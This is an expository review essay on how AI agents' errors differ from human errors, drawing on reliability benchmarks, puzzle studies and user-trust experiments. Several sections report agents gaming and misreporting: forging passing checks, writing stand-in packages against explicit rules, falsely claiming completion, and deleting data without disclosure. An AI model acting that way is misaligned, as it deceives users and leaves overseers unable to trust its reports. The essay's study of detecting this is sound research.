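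This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A run counts as recovered only if the agent solves the whole task, so harder tasks would also lower the rate. Rahman and colleagues call the contrast "directional" because it rests on smaller samples, and they list the fuller analysis as pending in their draft. AI judges decided whether an agent had acknowledged its mistake, using only what the agent wrote. The coding and computer-use runs came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and newer models may recover more often.

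The human labels alone show how one mistake leads to others. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in coding and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Yet about 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. A person who checked only the end of a run would usually see no sign of the failure, even if the agent never explicitly claimed success.

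Some agents went further and faked results by submitting placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. Agents also failed to report damage they had done. In one run scored as solved, the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, and the agents acknowledged no risk for 97% of those actions.

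### Tasks that nobody could complete

If researchers give an agent an impossible task, they know that any apparent success came from a shortcut. The agent should report the obstacle instead. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested agents that set up software by installing the packages it needs and then running its tests. Matter wrote software that required a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company server they couldn't reach.

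In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-Plus each made 16 attempts. In every attempt, the agent wrote its own stand-in for the missing package, and the tests passed. Two published set-up tools, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually did the same with other models and mostly recorded such runs as successes.

Telling the agent not to write stand-ins helped less than one might expect. Matter added a rule to SetupX's instructions that forbade them and told the agent to report the problem, but the agent still wrote a stand-in in 15 of 24 runs. In one run, it quoted the rule, wrote that it should report the failure, and then decided that it was only "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

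A tool for reporting problems had no effect by itself, and neither model used it. Cheating fell to 0 of 16 runs for both models when Matter combined the tool with a direct rule in the main instructions and an automatic stop once the agent filed a report. On Repo2Run, the same measures worked only after Matter changed how the agent issued commands and replaced the original prompt with one that emphasized passing tests less.

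This is a student report from Uppsala University, and its main experiment ran each model only 16 times under each set of measures, across two pieces of software. Matter also cites ImpossibleBench, an earlier study whose tests contradicted the written task. In that study, telling GPT-5 to stop and report the conflict cut cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on larger software projects.

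Matter counted a run as cheating if the tests passed, whatever the agent wrote at the end, so an agent that told the user about its stand-in would still count. The result shows how readily agents use a stand-in to pass the tests, but not how often they hide it from the user.

### How training could reward looking finished

Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program, another AI model or a person. If it can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, it gives both the same score, and the second usually takes less effort.

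A small calculation shows when this would favor a false report over an honest one. Suppose full marks are 1 and the agent has left part of the task undone. If it admits this, it gets partial credit a. If it presents the work as complete, it gets full marks when the grader misses the gap, which happens with probability m, the grader's miss rate. When the grader catches the gap, the agent loses k marks. The false report earns more on average if

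m − (1 − m)k > a

With pass-or-fail grading and no penalty, a and k are both zero, so any miss rate above zero favors the false report. Suppose instead, with invented values, that partial credit is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.6. If the grader misses half of the gaps, the false report earns 0.2 on average, less than the 0.3 for an honest one. On work that is harder to check, the grader might miss 80% of the gaps. The false report would then earn 0.68 on average, more than twice the reward for honesty, under the same penalty.

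In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that training has already had roughly this effect. He calls the result *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency to make work look successful across many kinds of task, sometimes at the expense of other aims. He suspects that the models have a mix of habits that scored well in training rather than a single coherent goal of appearing successful.

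His evidence is his own experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

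Another time, Greenblatt had an agent set up some new machines with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. He also built a safeguard that let an agent stop only after stating in writing that it had completed a checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote this when it wasn't true.

He gives few counts, and his use is unusual because he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming where a person follows along. He also concedes that a bad habit is often hard to tell from a lack of ability. An agent that doesn't mention a flaw may not have detected it.

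One AI company employee who replied to the essay accepted many of its observations but thought it was too pessimistic overall. He said current models generally admit their mistakes when asked, and don't plan ways to cover them up or strategically undermine their training. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes but was less sure that they don't plan to cover them up. Another reader pointed out that employees in large organisations also downplay their mistakes, because looking competent helps them get hired and promoted. That supports the incentive explanation, although a company can't retrain its staff the way a developer can retrain a model.

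The two sides also agree that companies have commercial reasons to fix the problem. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates about a 70% chance that the behavior will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as hard, relative to the models' abilities, as the ones he was using. He expects it to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like, because graders there have little basis for judging the work. The calculation above supports this expectation, since a company can raise the penalty for a false report but can apply it only to the gaps it finds.

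Companies publish some measurements in *system cards*, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Greenblatt thought the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave a better impression than his own use did. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls it the company's best-aligned model so far on "essentially every dimension we can measure". By the account of Greenblatt, who hadn't used the model and was judging from public documents, it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how often the model falsely reported success, which would require counting failed tasks and checking what the model told the user about each one.

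He adds that trends in such figures can mislead. In his experience, overselling is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. If a company reuses the same tasks, they become easier for each new model, and the rate of overselling can fall even if new models oversell no less often on work that is hard for them.

### Invention, habit or deception

An agent that failed to issue a refund might still write "your refund has been processed" for any of three reasons. Conversations about refunds often end with a confirmation, so the agent might be inventing a likely ending, much as Whisper filled silence with plausible sentences. It might have picked up a habit in training of presenting work as complete. Or it might be deliberately deceiving the user, keeping track of the failure and choosing words to hide it.

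How to oversee such an agent depends on why it reports success after failing. If it is inventing an ending, software that shows it the database record before it replies might be enough. If the false report is a habit, the agent's training might need to change, although asking it directly could expose many of the failures in the meantime. If the agent is deliberately deceiving people, neither its answer nor a declaration from it would be reliable.

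The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect in three experiments.

| Experiment | Invention | Learned habit | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent afterwards whether it finished | Often another unfounded answer | Usually a correct answer | False answers when it expects nobody to check |
| Vary whether it expects someone to check the database | Little change | Change only if the warning resembles something in training | False claims shift to work it expects to go unchecked |
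| Train copies with graders that can or can't see the database | Little difference in how they report failures | Fewer false claims from the copy whose grader could see it | Fewer false claims, mainly where it expects a similar check |

The existing evidence comes mostly from questioning the model afterwards. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer about the unfinished conversion as soon as Greenblatt asked. That counts against pure invention, because the model had access to the information. It also fits poorly with determined deception, since a deceiver would have had reason to keep up the story. But the question may have led the model to recheck its work, so the answer doesn't prove that the model was keeping track of the failure when it wrote the summary.

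Invention also doesn't fit Matter's runs well, because the agents wrote that the package was missing before they replaced it. Their reasoning reads as if they were talking themselves into breaking a rule. But Matter cautions that the logs show what an agent wrote before it acted, which may not be why it acted. The same caution applies to the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Invention may better explain the older models in AppWorld, which often read data from the apps, changed nothing and then recorded success, although a habit could produce the same pattern.

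A learned habit therefore best explains the recent models' behavior, but the evidence is thin. Either a habit or deliberate deception could produce the false checklist statements. The case for deception would be stronger if an agent actively concealed its failure, for example by altering a log to match its report, particularly if it did so only when it expected someone to read the log. None of these studies varied whether the agent expected its report to be checked, and none trained matched copies of a model with graders that differed only in what they could see.

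## How AI errors differ from human errors

The airline's AI agent announced a refund it had never made, as fluently as if it had made it. A human clerk who had botched the refund might have hesitated, or made other slips that put the customer on guard. Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that institutions depend on such signs. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so one calculus mistake usually comes with others. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit that they don't know something. Many safeguards assume mistakes of this sort. Casinos rotate their dealers because long spells at one task cause errors, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards.

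Schneier and Sanders think AI errors differ from human errors in their weirdness, not in their frequency or severity. They argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats, and its answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

This magazine essay offers examples rather than measurements, and some of its claims could be true even if others are false. For instance, a model could be overconfident and still fail in the same places every time.

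### Four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic measurements. It divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which engineers judge a system by more than its average performance.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Agreement between runs in outcome, in the actions taken and in cost |
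| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is right | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, explained below |
| Safety | How much harm the agent does when it breaks a rule | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of the violations |

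The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The second is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, and again under altered ones.

An overall score averages the first three dimensions. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall score rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, by Kirgis (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, plots the models' consistency on GAIA against their accuracy. The line is almost flat, with a slope of −0.03, so a model 50 percentage points more accurate than another would be 1.5 points less consistent.

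Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study with 14 models, that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. The researchers don't expect that, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

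### Whether the same task fails twice

Outcome consistency is the metric most relevant to the claim that AI errors occur at random. For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task the agent always solves (p = 1) or never solves (p = 0) scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its result on each task never changes, so its outcome consistency is 1. Agent B solves every task 80% of the time, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Both agents are 80% accurate, and a benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish them. But an airline could learn which requests agent A fails and send those to its staff. It couldn't do this with agent B, because any request might fail. Princeton CITP's *Comment on NIST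 AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, also argues that targeted fixes are possible only when the set of failures stays the same.

Agent B does have one advantage, which is that repeated runs can correct its errors. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a person wouldn't tolerate. If agent B's runs are independent and the right answers agree, a majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time, whereas five runs of agent A will still be right on only 80% of tasks. Koenecke and colleagues also relied on variation between runs when they compared two runs of Whisper to find invented text. Repetition is less useful for an agent that takes actions, because running a refund task five times could issue five refunds.

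In the 14-model version of the study, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. Readers later found a mistake in how that version stated the calculation, so the exact range may have changed, but the published paper still describes outcome consistency as low for all models. Using five runs per task also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task should score 0%, but chance agreement over five runs would give it about 20% on average, so a score of 30% is not far from what chance could produce.

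Accuracy also affects the outcome consistency score. An agent that is 95% accurate can't score below 0.81, even if its failures are spread evenly over all tasks. Kirgis reports that outcome consistency has improved, though more slowly than accuracy, and some of that improvement may come from the effect of higher accuracy on the score.

Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable next word every time. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. Agents in ordinary use often run with more randomness, so they may vary more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

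No people attempted these tasks, so the results show that agents are inconsistent but not that they are less consistent than people would be.

### Errors that cluster in unfamiliar places

Errors can vary between runs and still be concentrated in certain topics. Every model in Rabanser and colleagues' study was less accurate on the harder GAIA tasks, and on τ-bench the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. Errors also clustered within runs in Rahman and colleagues' study, where agents were much more likely to take a wrong step right after another. Schneier and Sanders' claim that errors show no clustering is therefore too strong, at least for agents.

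AI systems' errors may cluster in different places from people's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most frequent wrong answer was to color the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

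To reconstruct the rule behind a wrong answer, the team took a program that solves the puzzle and had a language model edit a few of its lines. They kept an edited program only if it produced the same wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the human errors they analysed. They also tested Qwen3.5-27B, and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, and the method reproduced between 51% and 63% of the models' errors.

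Both people's and models' faulty rules tended to be simpler than the correct rule, and their most common fault was relying on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. This fault accounted for 45% of the reconstructed human errors and 43% to 64% of the models'.

People and models differed more in how they used the examples. Among people's rules that fitted only some of the examples in the main puzzle set, 41% fitted the first one or more and 17% fitted the last. People may have settled on a rule early and stopped checking. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar but weaker pattern at its highest effort (36% against 22%). At medium effort, its rules fitted the last examples more often than the first, and the other two configurations showed no consistent difference.

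People and the models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model configuration's was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same puzzles were hard for both. Correlations between the model configurations were higher, at 0.49 to 0.82.

The study shows that many errors on these puzzles are recognisably human. But its method, which models errors as a few edits to a correct program, leaves about half of them unexplained. The strangest errors are probably in that half, because a few edits can't reproduce an answer that has little to do with the correct rule. The edits also can't lengthen the program, so errors that overcomplicate the rule are probably underrepresented.

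In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web app for practising three chess endgames that the player can win in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions on it were often illegal. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces movable but would at least check that the endgames worked. Mineault and colleagues ran the trial informally and expect newer models may do better, but it illustrates why they think the type of failure matters as well as the number.

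### Long tasks and fatigue

Models don't get tired, which should help them on long tasks, but Mineault and colleagues argue that people have a larger advantage because they notice when they are going wrong and change course.

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length it completes 80% of the time, divided by its time horizon, indicates how its risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is the same in every minute of work, the ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. A lower ratio means that the risk per minute falls as the work goes on. The ratio was close to 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, has been about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, and is 0.04 for people.

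Suppose that success falls with task length along a Weibull curve, a standard shape in reliability engineering. On tasks ten times as long as those completed half the time, about 0.1% of attempts would succeed with a ratio of 0.32, about 3% with a ratio of 0.2, and about 21% with the human ratio. The time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours between GPT-4 and Mythos, but the ratio hardly moved. The models became less likely to fail at any given length, but the way their success falls off on longer tasks did not become much more like that of people.

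The human figure is harder to interpret. A group that mixes skilled and unskilled people would also produce a low ratio, even if nobody recovered from a mistake, because the unskilled would fail even short tasks while the skilled completed long ones. The ratio also doesn't isolate fatigue, so it can't show how much models gain from not tiring.

### Confidence after the work is done

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after every attempt, to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They then scored the ratings in three ways:

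- *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The team grouped the answers by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracted the weighted average gap from 1.
- *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.
- The *Brier score* combines the two. In the form used here, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

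An agent can be well calibrated without being much help to a reviewer. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but a reviewer can't use those ratings to decide which results to check. If its accuracy rose to 90% and it always reported 90%, its Brier score would improve from 0.79 to 0.91, though it would be no better at spotting its own failures. The predictability part of the overall reliability score uses only the Brier score, so that part can improve through accuracy alone.

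Recent models are better calibrated, but how much better depends on the task. On GAIA, early models were overconfident, whereas recent Claude models' confidence ratings track their success rates much more closely. Claude Opus 4.7 is consistently underconfident. Kirgis found that GPT-5.4 was more extreme, reporting about 25% confidence when it was right 75% of the time. He suspects its developers overcorrected for the overconfidence of earlier models. On τ-bench, however, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved modestly.

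Some of the overconfidence researchers measured in the past came from errors in the benchmark. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. An agent that solves a task correctly and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent.

Discrimination has improved less. On GAIA, most agents could raise their accuracy somewhat by withholding the answers they were least sure of, but newer models were generally no better at this, and some were worse. On τ-bench, newer models have improved, but from a very low level. For most of them, confidence still identified failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

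Kirgis also cites AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that lets models decline to answer and measures the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. More capable models tend to have a higher share, but they don't necessarily give more wrong answers. Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, while a newer one answers 80 correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 5. The share rises from 50% to 75% even though the number of wrong answers halves. However, the newer model is less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly, which is the behavior Schneier and Sanders describe.

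Nearly all of this calibration evidence comes from one research group, and it measures the confidence ratings agents give when asked, not how confident their answers sound. An agent could rate its confidence in its work at 25% and still send the customer a closing message that expresses no doubt. The improvement therefore mainly helps organisations that collect the ratings and act on them.

### One word that misleads people and models

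Schneier and Sanders accept that people, like machines, are sensitive to wording, since the phrasing of a question can change the result of an opinion poll. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with two choices for a missing word. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". People and models did well on this. When the soup was on the table instead, the expected answer was "colder", but both often chose "warmer".

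Changing a noun that should make no difference could have an even larger effect. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people gave the expected answer, "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

People averaged 71% accuracy across all the scenes. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, averaged 61% but struggled with much the same types of scene. Its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89 across 22 combinations of scene type and question format.

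Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors well. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and, later in the same session, showed them again some of the questions they had got wrong. The participants tended to repeat their mistakes and even justify them. This also weakens the claim that human mistakes come with an admission of ignorance.

To see why the models resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off some of the models' *attention heads*, which pass information between the words of a text. Switching off heads that respond to the particular objects in a scene reduced the resemblance much more than switching off heads that respond to the scene's structure, such as who is north of what. This suggests that the models resemble people because they match patterns tied to specific content. The idea that people reason in the same way is an inference, since nobody can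 switch off parts of a person's reasoning to check.

Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings of an odd question. A reader could assume that the stove is mentioned because it has something to do with the stew. When over 99% of people give the same answer, it seems more likely that they interpreted the question the same way than that they all made the same mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which of two endings was more likely.

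Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents on instructions that kept their meaning but were reworded the way a hurried user might write them, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models handled these well on τ-bench. On GAIA, several lost much of their accuracy, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. A human colleague would probably understand such a message or ask what it meant, but the study didn't test people.

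The same agents handled tool faults and changed data formats well, which makes their trouble with rewording look stranger. However, the fault test was mild. The team injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but its published procedure retries each failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would fail permanently. The ambiguous errors in Lia and Dipta's experiment did more damage.

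### Severity

Schneier and Sanders said that severity doesn't distinguish AI mistakes from human ones, and these studies provide little evidence either way. Rabanser and colleagues rated safety on τ-bench by having an AI judge check the record of each run for violations such as unauthorised changes or wrong refunds. They multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and the worst kind as 1, and subtracted the result from 1 to get the safety score. Recent models committed fewer violations than older ones, and most violations were not of the worst kind.

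An average like this can hide rare disasters. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits the worst kind of violation in 2% of tasks. The team therefore left safety out of its overall reliability score. The team also cites a case where Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. People have deleted databases too, and finding out whether agents do so more often would require records of both doing the same work.

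### Which differences hold up

The evidence supports some of the claimed differences better than others, and for some kinds of system more than others.

| Claimed difference | Assessment | Systems that the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors don't cluster | Too strong. They do cluster, but often on different tasks from people's | Agents, and two open models on grid puzzles |
| The same task can succeed once and fail the next time | Well supported, but without a human comparison | Agents, including 2026 models |
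| Models are equally confident when right and wrong | Largely true of earlier models. Newer ones are better calibrated on GAIA, but most still can't pick out their own failures on τ-bench | Agents that rate their own work |
| Small changes in wording cause errors | True, but also true of people | Language models on everyday reasoning, and agents with reworded instructions |
| AI errors are no more severe | Untested | None of these studies compares agents with people |
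| Models recover from mistakes less well than people on long tasks | Plausible, but the evidence is indirect | Models on tasks of different lengths |

Two of the studies seem to disagree about whether better models fail in more human ways. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were about 90% and 87% accurate, well above the human average. They resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human errors from model errors using the reconstructed programs. The classifiers could identify errors from model configurations that were less accurate than people, but did not reliably beat chance on errors from the more accurate configurations.

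The two results are compatible because the first is about which questions a model gets wrong and the second is about what its wrong answers look like. A stronger model may fail on fewer of the questions people tend to get wrong, yet give wrong answers that could pass for a person's. If this pattern holds outside puzzles and short scenes, fewer wrong answers will look strange enough to alert a reviewer as models improve, and the reviewer will still have to check for errors in places where a person would seldom make them.

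## Why people misjudge where a system will fail

A reviewer has to guess where the system will fail in order to check the right places. People usually guess as they would about a colleague, assuming that someone who can do a hard task can also do a related easier one. For example, they usually wouldn't check whether an accountant who can consolidate the books of ten subsidiaries can add up a column of figures.

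Performance on one task can be a guide to performance on another in people because human skills are correlated. Students learn single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus and need the first to do the second. People also compensate for their weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a student who puts off studying, gets a D on a midterm and then works harder. The researchers think that current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, and that people's intuitions about how a model's behavior carries over from one task to another are therefore far off.

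*Jagged performance* means strong results on some tasks and failures on others that look similar or easier to a person. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies one possible cause in an artificial task. Networks learned to predict the next board in a series, where each board depended partly on a sum calculated from the previous one. They learned the sums without being trained on them, but unevenly, and this explained some of their prediction failures. It seems a network can become good at a task without reliably learning one of its steps, although the experiment doesn't establish that large models fail for the same reason.

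Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI by what humans find difficult. In their lab experiments, participants treated a failure on a task that is easy for humans, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence about the AI's overall performance. Raux told Zaino, in *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that people overreact to both. This can make them trust a system too little or too much. The AI answers in the experiment came from GPT-3.5, according to its registration, *Human learning about AI performance*. They are weak evidence about current models, but the study was about how people judge AI.

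### Consultants at the jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report that about half of them worked on 18 tasks for developing and marketing a new shoe. The team had tested these tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

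The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The team meant it to be about as complex as the shoe tasks, but designed it so that consultants using GPT-4 would succeed only if they guided the model.

| Access to AI | Correct answers | Coherence rating | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

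Ranking the three groups by how coherent their answers were would have put them in exactly the wrong order. The overview was a set of videos and documents on using the tool effectively. With about 120 people in each group, the 11-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the overview helped consultants recognise a problem GPT-4 would get wrong.

The team chose the problem because GPT-4 was likely to fail on it, so the results don't show how often consultants meet such problems in their work. The results also don't show whether the errors came from misjudgment or haste, since consultants with AI finished sooner and some may have suspected that the answer needed checking but not checked it. The study used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may well solve this problem.

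### A better model that does worse in use

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. Outside a benchmark, people choose which questions to give a model, and their choices depend on what they think it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, build this choice into the measure of performance:

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

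Here h(x | f) is question x's share of the questions people give model f, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. A better model answers more questions correctly, which raises t. But it may also change h by leading people to trust it with questions it can't answer.

In their example, the weaker of two models can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, but sees the stronger one succeed and assumes it can do all three. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind.

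| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | All right | All right |
| Single-variable calculus | All wrong | All wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | All wrong | All right |
| Questions the user delegates | 100, all arithmetic | 300, of all three kinds |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Performance in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model is at least as good on every question but scores lower in use. It also gives twice as many right answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer adds 1 to the value the user gets and a wrong one subtracts c, the weaker model is worth 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100c. The user is better off with the weaker model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it often would in medicine or law. A user who knew about the gap would give the stronger model 200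 questions and get 200 right answers.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is always possible if both models get some questions right and some wrong. Even when the stronger model is right on every question the weaker one gets right, some way of choosing questions gives the weaker model the higher score. The proof doesn't show how often people choose questions that way.

### What people infer from a single answer

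To study how people actually choose, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the team focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. It also trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimate. The model predicted that they would do so in 46% of cases after a wrong answer but only 32% after a right one.

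The team then compared the expectations this program predicted with the actual answers of eight models. For a user who delegates any question the model seems more likely than not to get right, GPT-4's answers matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who wants to be 99% sure the model is right, because mistakes would have serious consequences, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

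This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% setting, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place could be chance. The evidence is stronger that people would have trusted all eight models too much on the questions the models got wrong. At this setting, the score mostly reflects how much people would have doubted a model on those questions, and a score near 0.38 means they would have given it roughly a 60% chance of answering correctly.

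In one of the team's examples, Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly worked out which position a soccer player had after several players swapped places. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed. All the results come from models that are now old, and people's expectations may have changed since. The survey also showed participants only one answer before they revised their estimate, whereas regular users see many.

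### Why users meet the widest gaps

Even a user who knows an AI system's average score may encounter more errors than the score suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why, using a mathematical model without data. Tasks are arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered *knowledge points* and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next.

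The true answers drift randomly between the points, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at both ends, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average, so doubling the length of a gap doubles its average squared error.

Gans compares the knowledge points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 meters long. The average span is 5 meters. But out of every 10 meters, a person walking across spends 2 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average span the walker experiences is

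0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

If spans over 6 meters are unsafe, an engineer who averages the spans will approve the bridge, but a walker who goes by experience will not. They disagree because of the *inspection paradox*, in which a randomly chosen spot is more likely to be in a long gap than a short one, since long gaps take up more room. A benchmark with one question per gap has the same flaw as the engineer's average because it gives every gap equal weight. If the knowledge points are scattered completely at random, the gaps users encounter are on average twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is also twice what such a benchmark would show.

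### Denser knowledge and visible gaps

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with more knowledge points, which correspond to the pylons. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The average span falls to 2.5 meters and the average the walker experiences falls to 3.4 meters, but the walker's average is still 1.36 times the actual average, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve.

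However, adding pylons reduces the danger even though the ratio stays the same. On the denser bridge, no span exceeds the 6-meter limit. If the pylons stood at random, some spans would always exceed it, but these would soon become rare as pylons were added. With an average span of 5 meters, about 66% of the walk would be on spans longer than 6 meters. Doubling the number of pylons would reduce this to 31%, and doubling it again to 5%. The model therefore predicts that errors will remain uneven, but they need not remain common.

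Spacing the same pylons evenly would also help. If every span were 5 meters long, the walker would experience 5 meters instead of 6.8. Developers could do the equivalent for an AI model by collecting training data on the subjects where it fails most, or by giving it better search tools for those subjects. Gans calculates that the value of such targeted work, relative to adding knowledge at random, increases as the model's knowledge gets denser.

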